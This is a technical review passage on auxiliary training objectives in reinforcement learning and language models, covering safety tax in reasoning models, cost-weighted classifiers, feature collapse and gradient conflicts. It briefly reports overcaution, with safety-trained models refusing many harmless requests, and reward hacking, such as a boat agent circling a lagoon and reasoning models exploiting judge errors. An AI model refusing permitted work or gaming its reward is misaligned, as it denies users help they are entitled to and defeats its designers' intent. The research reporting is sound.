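Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether safety training lowers reasoning scores because the training text is unfamiliar to the model. They had the model, s1.1-7B, put each safety example into its own words before training on it. They used the original example when the rewrite was too long or commented on the instructions. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 percent on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3 percent of harmful prompts.

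| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own wording | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Rewording DirectRefusal in the model's own style cut the drop in score from 39 points to 9. The model still learned to refuse nearly as often, so training it to refuse can't have caused most of the original drop. Text in the model's own style presumably requires smaller changes to its weights, which leaves more of its earlier skills intact. But rewording helped much less with STAR-1, and the model still lost at least 9 points with each of the three datasets.

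The same experiments show that fine-tuning unrelated to safety can also lower scores. The chat model that s1.1-7B was trained from scored 57.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and reasoning training lowered this to 28.7 percent. None of the safety datasets used afterward lowered the score as much. Part of the drop from reasoning training may come from the test's 5,000-token limit, which a model that reasons at length is more likely to reach.

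*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did better still with reinforcement learning. It rewarded models separately for assessing whether a request was harmful, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful advice. It also trained them on mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems at the same time, and removed any part of a safety update that opposed the reasoning update.

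Average scores on five general tests hardly changed, going from 45.9 to 47.4 percent in a model with 1.5 billion weights, from 65.5 to 64.8 at 7 billion, and from 73.4 to 73.8 at 14 billion. At 7 billion, the average safety score rose from 44 to 93. Five other safety methods lowered that model's scores on the general tests by about 2 to 5.5 points.

Programming scores fell, however, which the average does not show. The 7-billion-weight model dropped from 39.8 to 33.7 percent on LiveCodeBench. Without the reasoning problems in its training, it dropped further, to 30.1 percent, so practising old skills helped here, as it had in InstructGPT. Comparing the models with their starting scores may still understate the harm from safety training, because the extra reasoning training might have raised their scores above that level if safety had not been included. Training on the same reasoning problems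 alone would show whether safety training held the models back.

Tests of mathematics and programming also do not measure unnecessary refusals, which users would notice. The 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5 percent of harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones before safety training, and 48 percent afterwards. When Sun and colleagues added such requests to the training data and rewarded helpful answers to them, the rate fell to 22 percent, while the safety score on two tests fell only from 99 to 96. The original rule did not require these refusals, and specifying in more detail when to answer removed more than half of the increase.

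The order of training may also matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic alignment data during pretraining and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

### Training a classifier on the user's exact costs

The language-model studies measured how one kind of training affected other tasks. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) instead found worse performance on the objective that the training itself specified. It studied image classifiers, some of which read chest X-rays while others recognised objects in small photographs.

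Missing a case of pneumonia is much worse than raising a false alarm. Engineers often build this into training by giving the serious class a larger weight, here 99 times that of any other class:

L = −w_y log p_y

where y is the correct class, w_y is its weight and p_y is the probability the classifier gives it. Autor and colleagues compared this with training the same network without weights and adjusting its probabilities afterwards:

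p′_y = w_y p_y / Σ w_k p_k

where the sum runs over all classes k. If the neutral classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 10 percent and there is one alternative, the adjusted figure is 9.9 / (9.9 + 0.9) ≈ 92 percent. The table gives the weighted loss on new images, averaged over five runs. Lower is better:

| Class with the large weight | Weights in training | Weights applied afterwards | Improvement |
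|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

Neutral training with the adjustment beat weighted training every time on the measure that the weighted classifier was trained on. The effect on final decisions was smaller. A score that weights correct classifications by their importance rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but did not change for an enlarged heart or lung infiltration. Without the adjustment, neutral training did worse than weighted training.

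Autor and colleagues explain that a classifier has to learn what the images show and also decide how to answer. Weighting the loss gives the right answers for a given state of knowledge, but it can reduce the benefit of learning more. For example, two equally common groups of patients might have a 50 and a 90 percent chance of pneumonia. The best weighted outputs are 99.0 and 99.9 percent, so the classifier can treat both groups almost alike. Telling them apart lowers the ordinary loss by 17 percent but the weighted loss by only 7 percent, which leaves gradient descent a flatter slope to follow.

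This explanation may be incomplete for the X-rays. The paper acknowledges that weighting can strengthen the benefit of learning at extreme probabilities, and pneumonia appeared in only 0.3 percent of the training images. Noise could also contribute, because among 1,000 X-rays with three cases of pneumonia, those three would dominate the weighted average and make it about as noisy as an unweighted average over 55 images. In either case, the weights would have made the training signal poorer.

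The experiment involves no agent or reward, but it directly tests specification. Both classifiers used the same kind of network and the same images, and both were evaluated with the same weighted loss. The only difference was whether the user's costs were applied during training or afterwards. In reinforcement learning, changing the reward also changes what the agent does and therefore the data it collects, whereas a classifier's predictions do not affect which images it is trained on. The better classifier applied the costs after training, so the result supports leaving them out of the training loss but not ignoring them altogether.

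## Why added objectives help in some cases and hurt in others

The cases differ in where the extra information came from and in whether it changed the behaviour that training rewards:

| Case | Source of the extra information | Changes the behaviour being optimised? | Effect on speed | Effect on final score | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNREAL: pixel control and reward prediction | The agent's own screens and rewards | No | About 10 times faster in mazes | Mean up from 54% to 87% of human | Reconstructing the image lowered final scores |
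| KataGo: ownership and score | Finished self-play games | Hardly (the search uses the predicted score) | About 1.65 times faster | Unknown, as ratings were still rising | One proposed score target would have slowed training, by Wu's estimate |
| SPR: future features | Later screens | No | Median up 20% after two hours of play | Not tested with long training | Collapse, if the targets can adapt to the predictions |
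| Exploration bonuses | The agent's own measure of novelty | Yes | Little evidence of a gain | Much higher in a few games, lower in many | Noisy TV |
| Reward shaping | A designer's idea of progress | Not if it comes from a potential | Often faster | Often similar | Collecting progress rewards forever |
| Hidden-state labels | The simulator's true state | No | Not measured separately | Return up from 0.46 to 0.89 on the largest counter | No gain if the agent already tracks the state |
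| Step rewards for reasoning | Judgements of each step | Yes, unless the scores cancel | Up to 6 times fewer updates | Up 7% in small models | Exploiting the judge's errors |
| Safety and preference training | People's rankings and example answers | Yes, by design | – | Lower on many benchmarks | Forgotten skills, needless refusals |

No single property of an added objective predicts whether it will help. Image reconstruction and pixel control both use the agent's own screens and leave the reward unchanged, but in the same mazes reconstruction lowered final scores while pixel control raised them. *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes the results for pixel control, reward prediction and next-state prediction as mixed, with substantial gains in some cases and marginal ones in others.

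### The objective gap and the training gap

Let π\* be the policy with the highest possible score J on the main objective. Let π_λ be the policy that would be best for the objective used in training, and π̂ the policy that training actually produces. The agent's shortfall has two parts:

J(π\*) − J(π̂) = [J(π\*) − J(π_λ)] + [J(π_λ) − J(π̂)]

The first bracket, the objective gap, is what the agent would lose even with perfect training, because the training objective differs from the main one. The second bracket, the training gap, is what the agent loses because training doesn't reach the optimum of the training objective, either because data or time runs out or because gradient descent gets stuck.

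An agent that trains on the main objective alone has an objective gap of zero, so an added loss can only leave that gap unchanged or widen it. But the added loss may also narrow the training gap. Suppose the best possible score is 100:

| Agent | Objective gap | Training gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, short training | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Added loss, short training | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Reward only, long training | 0 | 3 | 97 |
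| Added loss, long training | 5 | 1 | 94 |

After short training, the added loss lowers the ceiling by 5 points but raises the score by 25. The subset argument is correct about the ceiling, but it covers only the objective gap, and an agent that learns imperfectly may lose far more to the training gap. With long training, the added loss lowers the score instead, because more training shrinks the training gap and doesn't change the objective gap.

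*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes an auxiliary loss that helped early in training and hurt later in the Atari game Breakout. The loss rewarded a new agent for imitating a teacher, which was an agent whose own training had been stopped early. The new agent learned very quickly at first but levelled off well below an agent trained on reward alone. Switching the imitation loss off partway through let the agent keep its fast start and go on improving.

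The split also separates cases that look alike. Potential-based shaping has an objective gap of zero, so it can affect only the training gap. In the X-ray study by Autor and colleagues, putting the costs into the loss did not change the ideal classifier, but training ended further from it. InstructGPT shows that an added objective can also narrow the objective gap if the original objective was incomplete. Its reward from human rankings hardly depended on skills such as reading comprehension, and adding ordinary text to the training brought the objective closer to what the benchmarks measure.

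The training gap can even be negative. For example, a half-trained boat agent might finish the race more often than one that has fully learned to circle the lagoon.

### Local feedback and features learned before reward

Labels for parts of a result narrow the training gap by showing which of the network's predictions were wrong. For example, if KataGo loses a corner it predicted it would keep, the ownership labels show that this prediction was wrong. In the parity task of Wies and colleagues, a network trained without intermediate labels has an objective gap of zero, but no practical amount of gradient descent would close its training gap.

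Other targets help because they are available before any reward is. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments*, Lange, Krystiniak and colleagues (2023) trained a separate network on prediction tasks and passed its features to two standard agents, TD3 and SAC. In the hardest of their five environments, a robot arm has to slide a puck to a goal beyond the arm's reach. The reward is the negative distance between puck and goal, so it stays constant until the arm first hits the puck. TD3 learned nothing on this task by itself, but it could learn when given the separate network's features.

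Across the environments, predicting how the world would change worked better than predicting the reward. In the puck task, this is because an agent can predict a constant reward without learning anything about how the arm moves. The extra features made little difference on small, simple tasks such as balancing a pendulum, because an agent that can already solve a task has little room to improve.

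*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that a self-prediction loss was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others. The paper conjectures that the loss helps the value network retain information when the reward is uninformative, and it advises practitioners to test the loss on their own task.

### How features collapse without reward

A long period without reward can also damage the features a network already has. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) analysed this in a simplified agent whose value estimate is a weighted sum of its features. Until the agent finds a reward, the correct estimate for every state is zero. The agent can reach that estimate by setting the weights of the last layer to zero, after which the features receive no gradient and stop learning, or by shrinking the features themselves.

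Some features shrink much faster than others. Suppose an agent moves between two rooms on 10 percent of steps, and a nearby lamp switches on or off on 40 percent of steps. One feature is +1 in the left room and −1 in the right. If the agent is in the left room now, the feature's expected value at the next step is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Each step multiplies the expected value by this factor, μ. For a feature that is +1 when the lamp is on and −1 when it is off, μ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A feature with the same value in every state has μ = 1.

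These features are eigenvectors of the environment's transition matrix, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every other state, and the factors μ are their eigenvalues.

Lyle and Rowland studied an agent with very many value heads and fixed weights in the last layer. Without reward, a feature in this agent shrinks over training time t in proportion to

e^(−(1 − γμ)t)

They then gave each head its own randomly generated reward to predict. The features no longer shrink to zero, and each settles at a typical size proportional to 1/(1 − γμ). With γ = 0.99 and every feature starting at size 1, the example gives:

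| Feature | μ | Size at t = 10, no reward | Typical final size, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same value everywhere | 1 | 0.90 | 100 |
| Which room | 0.8 | 0.12 | 4.8 |
| Lamp on or off | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 1.2 |

Without reward, almost the only feature left is one that has the same value in every state. If the agent then finds a reward in one room when the lamp is on, it has to rebuild the features it needs. Predicting random rewards keeps the states distinguishable, even though those rewards carry no information about the real task.

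Lyle and Rowland tested this in Atari by adding random-reward heads to Double DQN, a variant of deep Q-learning. The agent generally did well in the games with sparse rewards, especially Montezuma's Revenge, although it had no exploration bonus. To the researchers' surprise, it also improved in games with frequent rewards, though learning was unstable in Seaquest.

The later paper *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) reports that random rewards can slow learning in complex games with frequent rewards, presumably because the random targets interfere with the real ones. The evidence that random rewards help is therefore stronger for games with sparse rewards than for games in general.

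### Lost plasticity

An agent's targets keep changing as it finds new rewards and revises its value estimates, so its network must stay able to learn new functions, an ability called plasticity. Lyle and colleagues began by measuring plasticity outside reinforcement learning. They trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised target network, then replaced the target network with a new one, 30 times in all. Small networks fitted each new target less well than the last, while very large ones, with around a million weights, fitted later targets better than earlier ones.

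The researchers then took copies of three Atari agents from different points in training and trained each copy for 50,000 steps to fit random targets. In most games, copies from later in training fit the targets modestly worse than earlier ones.

They also counted how many independent directions the features of 5,000 game states occupied, a number they call the feature rank. If it is low, the last layer can't easily give different values to different states. In games where Rainbow scored below the human level, agents with a low rank reached less than half the average human score, while those with a high rank tended to score more. A sufficient rank seems to be necessary for learning but doesn't guarantee it. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) adds that in some cases the rank rose while the network became worse at fitting certain kinds of new target.

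As a remedy, Lyle and colleagues added an auxiliary loss called InFeR. It gives the network ten extra outputs gᵢ and trains them to stay close to a multiple of their values at the start of training:

L = Σ (gᵢ(x; θ) − β·gᵢ(x; θ₀))²

Here x is the input, θ₀ is the starting weights, and β was 100. The targets are as arbitrary as random rewards, so any gain must come from their effect on learning. InFeR improved Rainbow's scores on average across 57 Atari games, with gains mostly in games where Rainbow was far below human level, including Montezuma's Revenge. It slowed learning in other games, such as Asteroids and Jamesbond.

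Two further tests help explain these results. Attaching an untrained network's features directly to the last layer did not help, so preserving some random features isn't enough, and InFeR must work through its effect on the earlier layers. In the games where InFeR had hurt performance, doubling the width of the layer it acts on reduced the harm, eliminated it or turned it into a gain.

This second test is some of the most direct evidence for the capacity version of the claim. An added loss lowered scores in a small network, and the drop was smaller in a larger network, as that version predicts. But small networks also have more to gain from some added losses. *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* found that a predictive loss improved and stabilised learning particularly in architectures with limited resources, where the harm should be greatest if the capacity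 version is right.

### Why self-prediction need not collapse

Training a network to predict its own features can protect it from collapse, even though constant features would make the prediction perfect. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) showed why a network may never reach that solution.

They studied a linear model. Let Z be a table with one row per state and one column per feature, and let P be the transition matrix, so PZ contains the expected features at the next step. A predictor A tries to match them with ZA. The prediction error is

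E = PZ − ZA

For simplicity, assume that the agent visits all states equally often. Assume also that A is always the best predictor for the current features. Then the error has no component along any feature, which in matrix terms means ZᵀE = 0. (If it had one, a better predictor could use it.) With gradients into the target blocked, training changes Z in the direction EAᵀ, so

Zᵀ(dZ/dt) = ZᵀEAᵀ = 0

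Every change is at right angles to the existing features. Training can rotate them but can't shrink them or make two different features identical.

The argument requires both a blocked gradient and an optimal predictor. In small simulations, the features began to collapse when Tang and colleagues let gradients flow into the target or added noise to the predictor. The noise result may explain why, in SPR's ablations, the agent played almost at random with a squared-error loss, even though the theorem covers squared error with blocked gradients. In a deep network the predictor lags behind the features, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

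The analysis also shows that if transitions between any two states are equally likely in both directions, training never decreases a measure that equals the sum of μ² over the features when those features are eigenvectors. In the rooms-and-lamp example, a network limited to two features would score highest with the constant feature and the room (1² + 0.8² = 1.64), compared with 1² + 0.2² = 1.04 for the constant feature and the lamp. Self-prediction thus favours features that change slowly and predictably. However, training can stop before it reaches the best set, and the measure can fall if the symmetry assumption doesn't hold.

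*A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this analysis to predictions that depend on the agent's action, like those in SPR. The features then reflect how the environment responds to each action rather than to the agent's average behaviour.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for environments the agent can only partly observe, and tests it in simulated walking and running. When gradients flowed into the target, both the rank of the features and the agent's returns fell. In 20 small grid worlds with sparse rewards, using a slowly moving copy of the encoder as the target preserved the rank best. The rank still declined when the gradient was blocked without slowing the target, and when there was no auxiliary loss.

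Ni and colleagues also showed that an agent doesn't need a separate loss for predicting reward if it has correct values and can predict its own features. The reward then follows from quantities it already has:

r(z, a) = Q(z, a) − γ·E[max Q(z′, a′)]

where z′ is the next set of features. They used this result to simplify an existing agent, removing its reward model and its planning. The simpler agent trained 50 percent faster, and on most of the walking and running tasks it learned from as little data as the original or less. It also clearly beat the same agent without the self-prediction loss on every task except the humanoid. Because the two agents differed in nothing else, the gain must have come from the features.

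Predicting reward can prevent collapse even without blocked gradients. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, trained an encoder on images containing zero to eight objects. Each action added or removed one object, and the reward was 1 only at one particular count. Self-prediction alone gave every image the same features. Reward prediction alone separated the counts into roughly three groups. Training on both produced nine clusters, one for each count.

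The reward has only two values, but features that predict both the reward and their own future must distinguish all nine object counts. For example, if the rewarded count is four, two and three objects both give a reward of 0, but adding an object to three brings a reward and adding one to two does not. The features must therefore represent two and three differently. Yu and colleagues proved this for environments without randomness, assuming that training drives both losses to zero.

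### Reconstruction, self-prediction and distracting inputs

The linear theory also gives a reason why reconstruction can lower final scores. *When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner et al., 2024) compared two auxiliary losses, predicting the next observation and predicting the next features, each combined with ordinary value learning.

Suppose the reward in the rooms-and-lamp example depends only on the lamp, and the network can represent only two features. The best two features for predicting the next observation are the constant and the room, but the value function needs the lamp. Voelcker and colleagues proved that in such cases, training on the combined loss can't settle at a point with the best possible value estimates, so the added loss opens an objective gap. With self-prediction, there is a point where the two features are the constant and the lamp, the value estimates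 are exact, and neither loss changes the features. The proof doesn't show that training will reach this point. If the network can represent three features, the conflict over the lamp disappears with either auxiliary loss.

Experiments in MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, tested the theory with 30 random seeds. Self-prediction was the better auxiliary loss in three games. When the value loss could not change the encoder, observation prediction was much better, and self-prediction sometimes learned no useful features. The theory had predicted this too, since features that predict observations are a safer choice when nothing about the reward is known. Neither auxiliary loss did worse than the plain agent in the unaltered games.

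Distracting inputs should hurt more if they are predictable. If the lamp toggles on half of all steps, μ is 0 and a self-predicting network gains nothing from representing it. If the lamp toggles on 1 percent of steps, μ is 0.98 and the network prioritizes representing the lamp over the room, even if the lamp is unrelated to the reward.

Voelcker and colleagues tested both kinds of distraction. With random noise added to the picture, self-prediction had a small advantage in some games. They then added two copies of another game, Freeway, played by random actions. This did much more harm, stopping some agents from learning at all, and neither auxiliary loss had a clear advantage. These results only partly support the theory, which favoured self-prediction especially when there were distractions.

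Ni and colleagues found a larger difference when they added pure noise, between 16 and 256 random numbers, to the observations in the walking and running tasks, with 12 seeds for each setting. As the noise grew, agents that predicted observations got worse much faster than those that predicted features. Agents without an auxiliary loss did worse still, which surprised Ni and colleagues because those agents never had to predict the noise. In the 20 grid worlds, where the observations were clean and the rewards sparse, predicting observations worked best. Ni and colleagues therefore recommend predicting features in noisy tasks and predicting observations in tasks with sparse rewards.

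Some randomness affects every kind of prediction. In *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023), a prediction loss kept the features of different states distinct and helped the agent learn in fewer training steps, but the benefit disappeared as the agent's moves became more random.

### When two losses pull in different directions

An added loss can slow learning even if it would do no harm in the end. Take two shared weights, and suppose that at some moment the gradient of the main loss is (1, 0) and that of the auxiliary loss is (−0.5, 1). For a small step of size α, the main loss falls by about

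α·(1, 0)·[(1, 0) + λ(−0.5, 1)] = α(1 − 0.5λ)

At λ = 1, the main task improves half as fast as it would alone. At λ = 2 it stops improving, and above 2 it gets worse. These are first-order estimates for one moment in training. The auxiliary loss also changes the second weight, and although this change has no immediate effect on the main loss, it may lead to features that help later.

A conflict can also be permanent. Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and the main task wants it to be 0 while the auxiliary task wants it to be 1. The combined loss is

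w² + λ(w − 1)²

and its minimum is at w = λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, w settles at about 0.09 and the main loss is 0.008. With λ = 1, w settles at 0.5 and the main loss is 0.25. More training can't improve this, because the whole error is now an objective gap.

Separate heads remove the conflict if the network has enough capacity. If two tasks share a feature w and output u·w and v·w, then setting w = 1, u = 0 and v = 1 makes both outputs exactly right. OG-SPR's adapters and the wider layer in the InFeR test seem to have helped similarly, by letting the network reduce one loss without increasing the other.

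But extra capacity can't remove a conflict over behaviour. The boat can't both finish the race and stay in the lagoon, however large its network is. This is a reason to expect that a flawed bonus or a strict constraint will still hurt performance as networks grow, while an auxiliary loss that only shapes features should do less harm.

The same auxiliary loss can help early in training and hurt later. In an example from Du and colleagues, the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². Starting from θ = −20, the two gradients are −60 and −40, so the auxiliary loss makes the first step two-thirds larger. The auxiliary gradient shrinks to zero as θ approaches 0. Between 0 and 10, the two gradients point in opposite directions, and with equal weights training ends at θ = 5, halfway between the minima of the two losses.

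### Gradient rules and plain weights

The simplest remedy is to lower λ or switch off the auxiliary loss, but the researcher has to know when. Du and colleagues proposed automating this decision at every step, using the cosine similarity between the two gradients. When the similarity is negative, only the main gradient updates the shared weights. In the example with two weights, the cosine is about −0.45, so the auxiliary loss would not be used. In the example with θ, both losses would be used until θ reaches 0, and the main loss alone would then move it to 10.

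A version of this rule that scales the auxiliary gradient by its similarity to the main gradient provably reaches a local minimum of the main loss if the steps are small enough. The objective gap then comes only from the main loss's own local minima, as it would without the auxiliary loss. The proof does not cover training speed, and the rule slows training in some of the paper's examples.

The similarity rule worked well with a teacher that was right only some of the time. In 1,000 small grid worlds, the teacher had learned to collect rewards of 5 and 10 points, and the researchers then removed the 10-point rewards. After 10,000 steps, an agent trained on reward alone averaged slightly more than 1 point. Adding the teacher's advice with a constant weight gave about 1 point, and the similarity rule gave about 3.

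With a perfect teacher, simply adding the two losses worked better than using the rule. Gradients estimated from a few samples are noisy, so the rule sometimes rejected useful guidance from the teacher. Noise may also delay the rule in blocking an unhelpful loss. In an image-recognition test with an unhelpful auxiliary task, the rule began to block that task only after about 15,000 steps.

Gradient surgery, which Tianhe Yu and others proposed in 2020, keeps more of the auxiliary gradient. If the two gradients conflict, it removes only the component that opposes the main one:

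g′_aux = g_aux − [(g_aux · g_main) / ‖g_main‖²]·g_main

In the example, (−0.5, 1) becomes (0, 1). The main task then progresses at full speed for any λ, to first order, and the auxiliary loss can still change the second weight. SAVeR², the safety method Sun and colleagues described, used the same idea to protect reasoning skills.

The original version treats all tasks as equally important and adjusts each gradient against the other. The main gradient becomes (0.8, 0.4), and the sum of the two is (0.8, 1.4), so the main task progresses at 80 percent of full speed. In the example with the single parameter w, the two gradients point in opposite directions whenever w is between 0 and 1, so the adjustment reduces both to zero and training stops at the current value of w. For an auxiliary loss, it is therefore safer to adjust only the auxiliary gradient.

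Later tests cast doubt on whether such methods justify their extra computation. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) compared specialised methods for training on several tasks with simply adding up the losses. With standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques, the plain sum matched or beat the specialised methods in popular supervised and reinforcement-learning benchmarks. Many of the specialised methods also need a separate gradient for each task, which takes more memory and time. The paper suggests that these methods may partly work as regularisers, in which case regularisation that needs less computation could provide much of the same benefit.

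Their comparison covers problems in which every task counts towards the result, whereas a researcher can discard an auxiliary loss. A constant weight would keep w fixed at λ/(1 + λ) however well the network is regularised. The main experiments by Du and colleagues compared their rule with constant weights, but not with a weight that falls on a schedule. For an auxiliary loss that helps early and hurts later, such a schedule would be the alternative to test, because it needs less computation.
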